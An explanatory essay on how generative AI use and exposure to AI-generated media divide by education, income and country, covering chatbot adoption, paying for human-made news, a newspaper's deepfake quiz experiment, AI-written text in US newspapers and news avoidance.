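In 2025, 49% of Europeans with higher education had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 26% of those with medium education and 22% of those with low education, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (Watanabe, 2026) compares this gap with the one in internet use when the internet was about as widespread. For each country, it uses the year in which overall internet use came within five percentage points of generative AI use in 2025.

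In 2025, 38% of Spaniards used generative AI, about the same share as used the internet in 2003 (37%). Generative AI was used by 51% of highly educated people and 20% of people with little education, a gap of 30 points. For the internet in 2003, the shares were 71% and 15%, a gap of 56 points. Across the 16 countries that Watanabe could match, the median gap was 29 points for generative AI and 56 for the internet, and the AI gap was smaller in 15 of them.

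The 16 countries leave out most of the places where the internet spread early, including Germany, France and the Nordic countries. The low-education group also includes teenagers who are still in school, and they are keen users of AI. In Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, people with low education used generative AI more than the average person did, which can hardly be because they had less schooling. When Watanabe accounted for the changed mix of education levels, which he could do for only seven or eight countries, the AI gap was still smaller than the internet gap, but by only 10 or 11 points. The ratio between the groups gave a weaker result, which failed his own test once he dropped the countries matched on their first year of internet data. It is reasonable to conclude that chatbots have so far spread less unequally than the internet did, but how much less is uncertain.

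### Who gets news from chatbots

A person can use a chatbot every day without learning anything about public affairs from it. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveyed about 97,500 people in 48 markets for its 2026 *Digital News Report* and found that 10% used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. In the United States, Gottfried and colleagues found that 13% of adults ever used one for news.

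People who use AI chatbots for news tend to follow the news closely already. The Reuters Institute uses the term "news lovers" for the respondents who get news most often and are most interested in it. They made up 22% of respondents but 38% of the people who used chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 18% of news lovers used chatbots for news weekly, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Only 1% of all respondents called AI their main source of news.

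These readers use chatbots in ways that fit this pattern. The most common use, reported by 42%, was to ask a follow-up question, and a third asked a chatbot to judge how reliable a source was. About 42% said they always or often clicked through to the original story, although people tend to overstate such habits. For these readers, a chatbot adds to an already large supply of news. If chatbots make people better informed, the benefit has so far gone mainly to those who needed it least, much as Tichenor, Donohue and Olien would have expected. But the Reuters Institute's profile covers readers' interest in news rather than their income or schooling, so it cannot show how far the use of chatbots for news divides by class.

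### Adopting early and retreating later

All these figures may reflect an early stage of adoption. Elites have often taken up a technology first and later limited their own use of it. If that happens with chatbots, heavy use could go from a sign of privilege in 2026 to a sign of disadvantage by 2040, in line with the prediction about the slop economy.

Something similar happened with the internet. *The Digital Divide Shifts to Differences in Usage* (van Deursen and van Dijk, 2014) reports that, in a representative survey of the Dutch population, people with little education spent more hours a day online in their spare time than highly educated people did. To find out why, the researchers sorted online activity into types such as news, personal development, social interaction and gaming, and found that the groups differed in what they did as well as how long they did it. *How Early Adopters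 Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) cites other studies in which educated people leaned towards email, news and looking things up, while less educated people spent more of their time on social media.

Children's screen time shows the same reversal more clearly. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed parents of children aged eight and under in 2017 and 2020. Both times, children in lower-income homes spent about twice as long a day with screens as children in higher-income homes. Tablets were once expensive toys, but by then they had become a cheaper way to keep a child occupied than an adult's time.

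In both cases, educated Dutch people and rich parents kept using the internet for work but cut back, relative to other people, on leisure use and on their children's use. If AI use followed the same course, the share of people using chatbots would become nearly equal across classes, while the hours spent on AI for amusement or company would become concentrated among people with less education.

There is no sign yet of the well-off using chatbots less. Personal use among graduates in NORC's surveys rose in every round of 2025, from 59% to 68% to 78%. Upper-income Americans were also twice as likely as lower-income ones to tell Pew that AI would be good for them personally (34% against 17%), and people usually keep using tools they expect to benefit from. Their jobs would also make it hard to cut back, since three-quarters of graduates told NORC in November 2025 that they used AI at work at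 least occasionally.

The evidence on leisure is thinner. Savoldi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people of lower socioeconomic status reported using chatbots for entertainment more than people of higher status. In Epoch AI's data, 47% of weekly users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, lived in households earning under $50,000, about twice the share among all adults, but that figure comes from only 39 users. Both results point towards the pattern seen with internet use, but van Deursen and van Dijk found a reversal in hours of use, which neither result measures.

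Using a chatbot may also increase the time people spend on their feeds. Blank and colleagues estimate that adopting ChatGPT raised the share of home browsing time that households spent on leisure sites, including Facebook and Instagram, by about 30 percentage points, while time spent on productive tasks did not change. They argue that ChatGPT sped up tasks such as research and job applications, and people spent the saved time on entertainment. To isolate ChatGPT's effect, they used households' browsing in 2021 to predict who would later find it useful. The estimate applies to the households this method picks out, and its size (leisure browsing more than quadruples) is hard to believe for the average household. If the direction is right, though, people who choose to use AI more may also see more ambient synthetic media.

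### Paid models and checked answers

Two people who use chatbots equally often may get very different answers. Axios reports that OpenAI had more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT, or about one in eighteen. Paying does not always give people access to the best system. When Axios was writing, OpenAI had initially released its Sol model only to selected partners, and Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a small number of trusted organisations. The people Axios calls "know-nots" may have a capable free chatbot on their phones and use it as a slightly better search engine. Companies tend to bring improvements to their free versions over time, so those versions get better even if they stay behind the paid ones.

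Skill in checking answers matters too, and it multiplies the effect of a better model. If a chatbot gets a share m of its answers wrong and the user catches a share c of those mistakes, the user ends up believing m × (1 − c) wrong answers. Suppose a free model is wrong 10% of the time and a paid one 4%, and that a careless user catches 20% of the mistakes and a careful one 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the two advantages combine:

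- A careless user of the free model believes 0.10 × 0.8, or 8 wrong answers in every hundred.
- A careful user of the free model believes 4.
- A careful user of the paid model believes 1.6.

A careless user of the free model is misled five times as often as a careful user of the paid one, although the models differ by a factor of only 2.5. If the people who pay are also the ones who check, modest gaps in model quality and in checking combine to produce a large gap in how often people are misled.

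It is uncertain whether they are the same people. NORC's data give little support to Morisco's assumption that educated users question chatbots more, since 61% of graduates had at least some trust in information from AI, against 41% of people with a high school education or less. Trust also rose with income, from 35% below $30,000 to 58% at $100,000 or more. But it rose with use too, from 20% among people who never used AI in their personal lives to 80% among daily users, and graduates use it more. They may trust it because they know where it is reliable, or because they have stopped checking. The level of trust also depends on the question. NORC found that half of adults had some or a lot of trust in AI's information, while in the Census Bureau's survey only 14% of people reporting AI use said they trusted what it told them.

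Savoldi and colleagues come closer to measuring skill. Only 39.5% of the chatbot users they surveyed had ever noticed an error or biased example in a chatbot's output. Chatbots in 2025 made mistakes often enough that many of the others had probably seen one without noticing. People who had received some AI training used chatbots more for learning, creative ideas and producing content, but no more or less for companionship or looking things up. The training may not have caused the difference, because people who already planned to use chatbots in these ways may have sought it out. The sample was self-selected, and 69% of respondents were graduates, compared with about 15% of the Italian population. The general public probably notices fewer errors than these respondents did.

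### Poorer countries and smaller languages

Daepp and Slaughter found that schoolwork made up a larger share of chatbot use in poorer countries, and leisure a larger share in richer ones. They used a language model to sort by purpose 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. The rank correlation with national income was −0.64 for schooling and 0.69 for leisure. The internet's history within rich countries would suggest the opposite pattern, but early users in poor countries were probably students and professionals with good connections, not a cross-section of the poor. Daepp and Slaughter also cite an estimate that fewer than one in a hundred visits to chatbot websites came from low-income countries in March 2024.

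Language adds a barrier that income alone does not explain. Daepp and Slaughter found that people in many Asian and African countries wrote to Copilot in English far more than the number of English speakers would predict, especially where models handled the local languages badly. Some languages have little web text for models to learn from. Brian Thompson and colleagues, in *A Shocking Amount of the Web Is Machine Translated* (2024), traced translations among 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages. Sentences that appeared in many languages tended to be poor translations, which suggests that software had produced them, and they made up a large part of the web text in languages with few resources online. Readers of these languages may therefore see a great deal of machine-made text without ever using a chatbot. Developers who train models on the same pages risk teaching them the translation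 mistakes, which would make chatbots worse in the languages where they are already weakest.

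## Paying for human-made news and media

Miklian and Hoelscher expect payment to divide audiences, and economists describe such a split with a simple rule. Let Δq be the gap in quality between paid and free media, p the price of a subscription, and θ the amount of money a person would give up for one more unit of quality. The person subscribes when

θ × Δq ≥ p.

Suppose θ is spread evenly from 0 to 10 across a population and a subscription costs 8. If Δq is 1, only people whose θ is at least 8 subscribe, which is 20% of the population. If cheap synthetic media then makes the free feeds worse while the newspaper stays the same, Δq might grow to 1.5. The cut-off would fall to 8 ÷ 1.5, or about 5.3, and 47% would subscribe.

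Income and interest both affect θ. A surgeon and a hospital porter may agree on how much better the newspaper is than their feeds, but the porter's θ is lower because he has to give up more to pay for it. Someone bored by public affairs also has a lower θ, because they gain little from better coverage. Δq is the gap in quality that the reader perceives, so people who mistake synthetic pictures for photographs see no decline in their feeds and have no new reason to pay.

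### Who pays for news

The share of people who pay for online news is flat at 17% across 20 countries, according to the Reuters Institute's 2026 figures. That share should be rising if AI slop were widening the gap in quality. *Subscription, utility, and brand* (2026), from the University of Navarra, reports an average of 15% across a wider group of 42 countries, with rates from 40% in Norway to 9% in Spain.

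Payment varies with income and education. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans pay for news when they encounter paywalls* (2025) reports that 17% of 9,482 American adults surveyed in March 2025 had subscribed to, donated to or become a member of a news source in the past year. The Spanish figures cover digital news only.

| Comparison | Lower group | Higher group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, lowest and highest income | 8% | 30% | 3.8 |
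| United States, high school or less and college degree | 9% | 27% | 3.0 |
| Spain, lower and higher income | 9% | 13% | 1.4 |
| Spain, lower and higher education | 6% | 13% | 2.2 |

Americans with higher incomes are much more likely to pay for news, but 70% of the highest-income group pay for none. Most affluent Americans therefore cannot be avoiding AI-generated media by paying for news. A second Pew Research Center survey, in December 2025, found almost the same pattern. *Few say Americans have a responsibility to pay for news* reports that 16% of Americans overall, 30% of upper-income Americans and 35% of Americans with postgraduate degrees pay for news.

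Pew also asked non-payers for their main reason, and the answers fit the terms of the pricing rule fairly well. About half (49%) said they could find plenty of free news, which amounts to a small Δq. Another 32% were not interested enough, which is a low θ, and 8% thought the news was not good enough to pay for. Only 10%, or about 8% of all U.S. adults, said it was too expensive. Even if all of them subscribed after a price cut, three-quarters of U.S. adults would still not be paying. When people hit a paywall, they usually look for the information elsewhere (53%) or give up (32%), and only 1% usually pay.

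In Spain, too, paying for news is more closely tied to interest in it than to income. Among people extremely interested in the news, 20% pay, compared with 4% of the uninterested. Trust matters much less. Among interested people, 15% of those who trust the news pay, compared with 13% of those who don't.

The rule can also show how the gap in payment rates between American income groups would change if free media got worse. If the price is 8, Δq is 1, and θ is again spread evenly from zero within each group, payment rates of 8% and 30% imply that θ goes up to about 8.7 in the lowest-income group and 11.4 in the highest. If Δq increased to 1.5, the rates would rise to 39% and 53%, and the gap between them would shrink from 22 percentage points to 15.

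Miklian and Hoelscher expect the opposite, and this result depends on the assumption that many poorer people are close to subscribing. If their θ went no higher than 5, none of them would pay at either value of Δq, and the gap would grow with every richer person who subscribed. Pew found that a third of non-payers are not interested enough to pay, which makes this second version more plausible for a large part of the population. The rule also covers only one subscription, while readers who want several sources have to pay for each one. One man in his forties told a Pew focus group, "I can't do $5 for 20 people."

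### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

Synthetic media might increase demand for a trusted newspaper even if it makes people trust the newspaper less. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, assume that readers want accurate information and that AI fakes add noise to every source. A newsroom that checks its pictures keeps some of the noise out. If fakes add 10 units of noise to free feeds and 4 to the newspaper, both become less reliable, but the newspaper's lead grows by 6, which raises Δq in the pricing rule.

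Campante and colleagues tested this with Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected Munich newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper emailed a quiz to subscribers and showed it in a pop-up window to 1% of visitors to its site. The 17,199 people who took the quiz each saw three pairs of pictures. The researchers randomly assigned about half of these people to say which picture in each pair was AI-generated. The rest, the control group, saw only real pictures and said which countries the pictures came from.

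People who took the AI quiz got 28% of the answers right, compared with 88% in the control group, and rated its difficulty at 4.7 out of 6, compared with 1.5. The newspaper could also link the answers of about 6,000 participants to their later visits and subscriptions. The table gives the effects of the AI quiz relative to the control quiz, some in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

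| Outcome | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation | +0.31 s.d. |
| Trust in news outlets and platforms | −0.05 s.d. |
| Stated willingness to pay | no detectable change |
| Daily visits to the newspaper, first three days | +2.5% |
| Daily visits, after ten days | no detectable change |
| Subscribers still subscribed after five months | +1.1 percentage points |

The trust figure comes from the July 2026 version of the work, while the 2025 abstract gives a fall of 0.1. Both are small. Trust fell even in Süddeutsche Zeitung, but from a very high level of 2.91 out of 3.

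The effect on subscriptions matters most for the pricing rule. Few subscribers cancel in any five months, so 1.1 points is about a third of all cancellations, and Campante and colleagues estimate that it would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper. But the quiz prevented only about one subscriber in ninety from cancelling. That may be why stated willingness to pay did not change, since an average over thousands of people can hide a change among the few who were about to cancel.

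The response seems to have come from heavy readers, who already averaged more than 11 visits a day. They made about 0.26 more visits a day in the first five days, while light readers' visits did not change. If reminders of AI fakes generally work this way, they will lead committed readers to good journalism more often and have no effect on everyone else.

The experiment could not show whether fakes turn non-readers into subscribers, because 94% of the participants already subscribed. Nearly half were 60 or older, and all of them had chosen to take a newspaper's quiz. Campante and colleagues give no results by income. The worry about misinformation may also fade, since a follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no effect on it. Campante and colleagues have since run a larger trial with about 150,000 subscribers and deepfake videos. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes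 and their Impact on News Consumption* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) describes the trial but gives no results.

### A market without a middle

Süddeutsche Zeitung is one careful outlet. To work out what happens to a whole market, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, build a model in which consumers choose among human-made work, AI-made work and nothing. A consumer who buys something of quality q gains

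U = θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD),

where D is the volume of AI-made content on the market. The first two terms are the pricing rule again. The last is a penalty for "information pollution", the trouble of finding anything good among so much synthetic material. β sets how much the trouble bothers people, and η is a scaling factor.

A human creator's costs rise steeply with quality. AI costs almost nothing to run, but its quality cannot exceed a ceiling. Zhang and Zhang set the cost of AI at 5% of the human cost and its quality ceiling at 65% of human quality.

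Creators in the middle of the market fare worst. Suppose, to simplify, that human work always costs 1.00 to make and AI work 0.05, and that a reader will pay 5 for each unit of quality (θ = 5). The human version has to sell for at least 0.95 more, so this reader will choose it only if its quality is higher by 0.95 ÷ 5, or 0.19. Human work of quality 0.84 can sell to this reader, but work of quality 0.75 can't, even though it is better than anything AI makes. Creators at that level switch to AI or leave, and the market splits into cheap synthetic material and expensive human work, which Zhang and Zhang call "bifurcation".

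In their simulation of 1,000 consumers, 14.4% buy human-made work before AI arrives and 12.8% do afterward. Another 35.4% buy AI-made work, mostly people with a low θ who had previously bought nothing. Most buyers therefore get worse material than the minority who buy human-made work, but more than they had before, and measured consumer benefit roughly quadruples. As β increases, the pollution penalty grows until more AI content makes people worse off overall.

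Some of these results follow directly from the assumptions. Zhang and Zhang searched for settings under which some but not all human creators would survive, so the survival of a small elite is not an independent finding. In their model, θ represents a taste for quality and has no link to income. The pollution penalty also falls equally on everyone, so subscribers get better articles but still have to search through the same slop to find them. That is less of an escape than Miklian and Hoelscher describe.

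The share of people who would choose human work depends most on the ceiling on AI quality. With θ spread from 0 to 10 and the simplified costs above, 73% of people would choose human work of quality 1.00 over AI work of quality 0.65. If the ceiling rose to 0.90, only 5% would.

AI has already surpassed people at designing at least one product, small computer games. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, had people design games with an AI coding agent, had an AI design others alone, and asked consumers to bid real money to play them. Across three studies with 1,025 participants, consumers bid more for the AI's own games. In the first study, the average bid was 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. Games by professionals in creative jobs, including game developers, also drew lower bids than the AI's. A minute-long game is very different from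 an investigation into a city's finances, which requires somebody to obtain documents and persuade people to talk. But where AI work is as good as human work or better, Δq is zero or negative, and people will pay for human work only if they value the fact that a person made it.

### Whether people pay extra for human work

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for an AI-generated equivalent. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants rated creative writing lower if they believed AI had written it or helped to write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people liked identical paintings less under an AI label,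 and another in which readers preferred news articles labelled as human-written, even though the computer-written versions had scored higher for credibility when readers didn't know their origin.

Lower ratings do not seem to lead to lower payments. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told half the participants that ChatGPT was the author and let the other half believe it was Brown. They then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each person would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. They drew a price at random and charged it only to people who had offered at least that much, so nobody could gain by understating what they would pay.

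The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 s.d. It changed the average amount participants offered for the story by 0.2 cents, or about 1%, and the amount of work they offered by a similar proportion. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The roughly 37% of participants who said they would pay more for human writing rated the AI-labelled story half a standard deviation lower, but the label did not change their offers either. Conlon and Schwardmann found the same thing with games. Consumers bid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know who had made them, and 6.0 cents more when they did.

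These experiments do not appear to include a breakdown by income, so they leave open whether richer people will pay more for human work. Abel and Johnson come closest. They found no significant difference in the label's effect by education or age, and they asked for bids in minutes as well as money, partly because money bids reflect what people can afford. Neither measure showed an effect. However, participants were already halfway through the story, and they chose in private with only a 50-cent bonus at stake. Someone who pays €40 for a hand-bound book may partly want other people to see it, and the experiment could not measure that motive.

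There is strong evidence that affluent people pay more for news, but weak evidence that they do so because it is human-made. The most common reasons Spanish subscribers gave were useful news they could not get free and content they enjoyed, each cited by 29%.

### AI-written text in newspapers

Newspapers publish AI-written text too. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram's detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1% as wholly or partly AI-written. Pangram's chief executive is a co-author, but the detector seems reliable on this kind of text. It flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when almost nobody used chatbots to write them.

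AI text appeared in 1.7% of articles in newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and in 9.3% of articles in smaller ones. The gap is narrower, 5.0% against 8.5%, when each newspaper counts equally, regardless of how many articles it publishes. AI text appeared in 31% of articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish, compared with 8% of articles in English.

At the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, the AI detector Pangram flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces and 0.71% of news articles as containing AI text. Guest contributors, including senators, chief executives and Nobel laureates, wrote most of the flagged opinion pieces, while veteran columnists wrote almost none. Most of these pieces mix human and AI writing, so in many cases the writer may only have used a chatbot to edit.

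This counts against the idea that money buys human-made news, but the numbers are small. A subscriber who reads 80 news articles and 20 opinion pieces from the three national papers would see about 1.5 that contain AI text. A reader of 100 articles from smaller papers would see about nine. Both rates are well below the 25% of Facebook posts that GPTZero flagged in 2026, though the newspaper figures are a year older and have probably risen.

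This pattern is consistent with the slop economy, since AI text is rarest in the most prestigious papers and most common in small local papers and the Spanish-language press. Readers may pay for a local paper and still get machine-written articles, usually without knowing. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, 96.5% of authors did not disclose any AI use.

AI text also lowers the quality of what subscribers buy. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that the detector had classed as AI-generated and 100 it had classed as human-written. They found made-up or incorrect claims, such as invented quotations and wrong dates, in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. But only about 5% of all articles were fully AI-generated, so at these rates roughly two-thirds of the articles with errors would still be human-written.

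### Public broadcasters

In many countries people can get good news without paying at the point of use. German households pay a compulsory monthly levy for the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF whether or not they watch, so watching costs nothing extra. For someone who watches, the relevant Δq is the gap between a newspaper and ARD, which is much smaller than the gap between a newspaper and TikTok. If that gap is 0.5 and the price is 8, the cut-off for θ is 16 and nobody in the original example subscribes, though they also have much less need to.

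Readers of Süddeutsche Zeitung seem to trust the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF nearly as much as the newspaper they subscribe to. In the control group, they rated their trust in ARD and ZDF at 2.8 out of 3, compared with 0.82 for the tabloid Bild and 0.26 for TikTok. Other Germans may rate these outlets differently.

Under the pricing rule, countries with strong public broadcasters should have few news subscribers. Yet Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark have some of the strongest public broadcasters and are among the countries where people are most likely to pay for news. Wealth and a long-standing habit of reading newspapers may explain this, or public broadcasting may keep people interested in news and so raise θ.

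Public broadcasting removes the price but cannot make uninterested people watch. Its funding is also politically vulnerable. In the United States, where the income gap in paying for news is large, Congress withdrew federal funding for public broadcasting in 2025. Only 10% of Americans told Pew that government should be the main funder of news organisations, while 45% chose advertising, which already funds the free feeds.

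### Fewer visitors from search

Even if synthetic media makes good journalism more valuable, publishers have to reach the people who might pay for it. Many readers first arrive through a search engine, read a few free articles and later subscribe. An AI summary that answers their question on the search page gives them less reason to click. Because traffic from search and social media is unreliable, publishers have come to rely more on subscribers. In a Reuters Institute survey cited in the City and Regional Magazine Association's *Subscriptions Are Rising at Big News Publishers*, 76% of respondents named subscriptions and memberships as a revenue focus, ahead of display advertising at 68%.

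Losing visitors can cancel out the gain from a wider quality gap. In the original example, slop raised the share of people willing to subscribe from 20% to 47%, but that assumed everybody knew the newspaper existed. If only 43% of those willing to subscribe come across it, subscriptions fall back to 20%. A publisher that loses advertising income along with its visitors may also have to charge more. At a price of 10 instead of 8, the share willing to subscribe falls from 47% to 33%. Either effect could help explain why payment has stayed flat while AI-generated media has spread.

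Free sites that depend on advertising are even more exposed. If they close, cut reporters or put up paywalls, Δq widens again, this time because free media has lost good journalism. Established subscribers would hardly notice. The people most affected would be those who used to come across newspaper articles while searching for something else, and there are fewer of them each year. The share of people who get news only from social media and other platforms rose from 6% to 12% in five years (Press Gazette, 2026), and people who never visit a news site never decide whether to pay for one.

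## News avoidance and who stops following the news

News avoidance means seeing little or no news, either by choice or because other content crowds it out. It is the easiest way to opt out of AI-written news because it requires no subscription or skill. Someone who gives up newspapers avoids their AI-written articles along with the rest of the paper, but may spend the time saved in feeds that contain more synthetic media.

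### What counts as avoiding the news

Some people avoid the news intentionally, usually because they find it too negative, distrust it or feel overloaded by it, according to the Constructive Institute, a Danish journalism centre. Others avoid it unintentionally, without making any decision about news. Calmer reporting might win back a man who deleted his news app after a bad week, but his brother, who opens YouTube every evening for football highlights and rarely thinks about politics, would never see it.

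Consistent avoidance refers to behaviour, whatever the motive. In *Avoiding the News* (2023), Toff, Palmer and Nielsen apply the term to people who say they consume news less than once a month or never. They interviewed more than a hundred such people in Britain, Spain and the United States, and found that motives are hard to separate. Their *So who are the consistent news avoiders?* describes Sofía, a 20-year-old student from a working-class part of Madrid. She asks her mother to switch off the television when politicians appear, which looks intentional. But she has never followed the news and would rather hear about music, makeup and fashion, which looks like a preference for other things.

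Depending on the definition, anywhere from 3% to 42% of people avoid the news.

| Measure | Share of people | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes or often try to avoid news | 42% | 48 countries and territories, 2026 |
| Casual users, who typically see news once a week and have little interest in it | 25% | the same |
| Get news only from social media and video networks | 12% | the same |
| See news less than once a month or never | 3% | 46 countries and territories, by 2023 |
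| See news less than once a month or never | about 8% | United States, 2024 |

### Why the figures differ so much

The 42% figure comes from asking people, "Do you find yourself actively trying to avoid news these days?" People who answer yes may still see plenty of news. In Spain, Britain and the United States, the correlation between reporting avoidance and consuming news is only about −0.28, so the answers account for roughly 8% of the variation in how much news people consume. Benjamin Toff told the Columbia Journalism Review in *'I'll Hear About It Eventually'* (2025) that people have to come across news often to actively avoid it.

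The avoidance question also misses some people who rarely or never see news. Among Americans who see news less than once a month, about 31% say they never avoid it or do so only occasionally. In 2024, 43% of Americans reported some avoidance, and about 8% were consistent avoiders. Even if all the consistent avoiders were among that 43%, they would make up less than a fifth of the group.

The same mismatch between news avoidance and daily news use appears across age groups. The Reuters Institute found that 42% of young people sometimes or often avoid the news, the same share as all adults. But only 64% of people aged 18 to 24 consume news daily, compared with 87% of people aged 55 and over.

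People also disagree about what news is. Didi Ogba, a 22-year-old who works in finance in New York, told the Columbia Journalism Review that she no longer watches or reads the news. She hears about events from her mother, a friend or TikTok. A survey could reasonably count her as a news avoider or as someone who gets her news on TikTok.

In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 1* (2026), the institute's director, Mitali Mukherjee, says news avoidance is as much an attitude as a behaviour. The attitude can change quickly. Avoidance rose by nine percentage points in Norway and seven in Denmark in a single year, and the institute suspects that the Greenland crisis and two scandals involving Norway's crown princess put people off the news. The rise seems unlikely to mean that 9% of Norwegians lost touch with public affairs that year.

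### What has changed since 2017

The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that news avoidance has grown from 29% in 2017, when the institute began measuring it, to 42%, though it did not rise in the past year. It also reports that casual users grew from 16% to 25% of respondents between 2021 and 2026, while news lovers shrank from 29% to 22%.

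This is better evidence than the avoidance figure that people are losing touch with news, because the grouping depends partly on how often they get it. But 2021 was a pandemic year with unusually high interest, which makes the later fall look steeper. The remaining news lovers are about as engaged and as willing to pay as before. The institute thinks many of the 12% who rely only on social media and video networks are in effect withdrawing from news, seeing it only occasionally while doing something else online.

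### Who the consistent avoiders are

Toff told Suárez (2024), in *Why millions of Americans avoid the news*, that consistent news avoiders are more likely to be young and working-class and less likely to have a college degree. He said women are only slightly more likely than men to be consistent avoiders, and called lack of interest in politics a "huge predictor". Consistent avoiders are more often on the right in the United States, but more often on the left in most other countries.

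The gaps in class and education cannot be very large in percentage points, because only 8% of Americans are consistent avoiders. If the less educated half of Americans were twice as likely to be consistent avoiders as the more educated half, the rates would be about 11% and 5%, and nearly nine in ten of the less educated half would still see news at least once a month. The group is still large enough to matter, since Toff and colleagues calculate that more Americans consistently avoid news than read The Atlantic online, one of the publications Miklian and Hoelscher associate with the affluent.

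Education is much more weakly linked to whether people say they avoid the news. Toff and Antonis Kalogeropoulos scored how often people said they did so on a scale from 0 (never) to 3 (often). They found that women and younger people avoided news more often but that education had no consistent effect, as Nieman Lab (2020) reported. Graduates seem about as likely as anyone else to want a break from the news, but they are more likely to keep following it.

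Part of the class difference comes from the demands of daily life. Some of Toff's interviewees worked full time while caring for children and an ageing parent, and had no energy left for the news. The same pressures may help explain the gender gap. *No time or tech for online news* (Tabor, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, 2026) combines surveys with browser and phone app tracking in Britain and Brazil, and links women's lower use of online news to social and digital inequalities.

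Consistent avoiders have much the same complaints about the news as people who follow it. According to Palmer and Toff (2020), in *What Does It Take*, they differ in that they see following the news as a large burden with little benefit, and they lack a "news community", meaning people around them who follow the news and talk about it. The burden is mostly time and effort, so free access would not remove it. Some who had tried to start said that the stories were hard to understand and full of jargon. Toff compares their position to joining a television drama in its fourth season without knowing the characters. Someone whose colleagues discuss the headlines at lunch gets the background explained and has a reason to keep following the news.

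### Prior's argument about media choice

Markus Prior, an American political scientist, argued in the 2000s that more media choice would let people uninterested in news stop following it. In the 1970s, the three main American television networks broadcast their news at about the same time in the early evening. Viewers who would have preferred a comedy often watched anyway, because the alternative was to switch off, and they learned some politics. Cable television, and then the internet, gave these viewers something else to watch and gave people who liked news far more of it.

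An invented example shows how this can widen the gap in news viewing without changing the average much. Suppose 30 of 100 viewers like news and 70 prefer entertainment. When every channel shows the news, all 30 news fans watch for half an hour, and so do 40 of the others, so the 70 others average about 17 minutes. After cable arrives, the fans watch for an hour and the others watch none. The overall average falls only from 21 minutes to 18, but the gap between the two groups grows from 13 minutes to 60.

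In Prior's account, whether people keep following the news depends on their tastes. Income makes no difference to how easily a sports fan can stop following the news, or to how much someone who loves politics gains from more media choice. More choice would produce a class divide only if interest in news varies with class, or if class affects how well people find news when they have to look for it themselves.

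Some of the long-run evidence supports him. Annual Swedish surveys from 1986 to 2010 show people dividing further into news seekers and avoiders, with political interest becoming a stronger predictor of who followed the news. British data also support him. The Reuters Institute's *Social Inequalities in News Consumption* measured inequality in the number of news sources people used with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient was 0.42 for offline news and 0.55 for online news, compared with 0.36 for British incomes. If half the population used no sources and the other half all used the same number, it would be 0.50. The measure counts sources, however, so a person who reads one good newspaper closely counts as using less news than someone who skims five websites.

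In more recent work, education matters more consistently than interest. *Inequalities in offline and online news media environments across six countries* (2026) uses surveys from 2015 to 2024. In all six countries, the number of news sources people used was more unequal online than offline, and in most years education was a significantly stronger predictor of online news use than of offline use. Evidence on the role of interest was mixed. These results are hard to explain by taste alone. The share of people who get news from television has fallen by 13 percentage points since 2020. Because news use is more unequal online, this shift could widen the gap even if people's habits within each medium stayed the same.

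In 2016, Americans with little formal education were only slightly less interested in news than the general public and slightly less likely to go directly to news sites. By 2025 both gaps were much wider, according to Briefly's *The diploma divide continues to grow*.

Norway fits Prior's theory less well. Annual surveys from 1997 to 2016, when Norwegians moved much of their media use online, show that news avoidance increased only marginally, because online news largely made up for the decline in traditional media. But avoidance became increasingly concentrated among people with less education, and it is unclear whether a few minutes of online headlines replace a newspaper. Prior also expected choice to widen gaps in political knowledge, but post-election surveys from many countries show no sign of this in most of them.

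On balance, wider choice seems to have changed who stops following the news more clearly than how many people do. Public broadcasting may explain some of the difference between countries. Toff says that places that invest more in it have much higher news engagement, and the United States invests very little.

### A selective reader and someone who has stopped looking

Miklian and Hoelscher expect affluent people to escape low-quality material. But disadvantaged people are the most likely to stop following the news altogether. Because the journalism they give up is mostly human-made, this tends to increase the AI-generated share of what they see.

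Suppose Maria spends an hour a day on feeds that are 20% synthetic and half an hour on a newspaper that is 2% synthetic. The synthetic share of her media time is (60 × 20% + 30 × 2%) ÷ 90, or 14%. If she gives up the newspaper, that share rises to 20%, whether she spends the free half hour gardening or on the feeds. Her synthetic viewing falls from 12.6 to 12 minutes a day if she gardens and rises to 18 minutes if she spends the time on the feeds.

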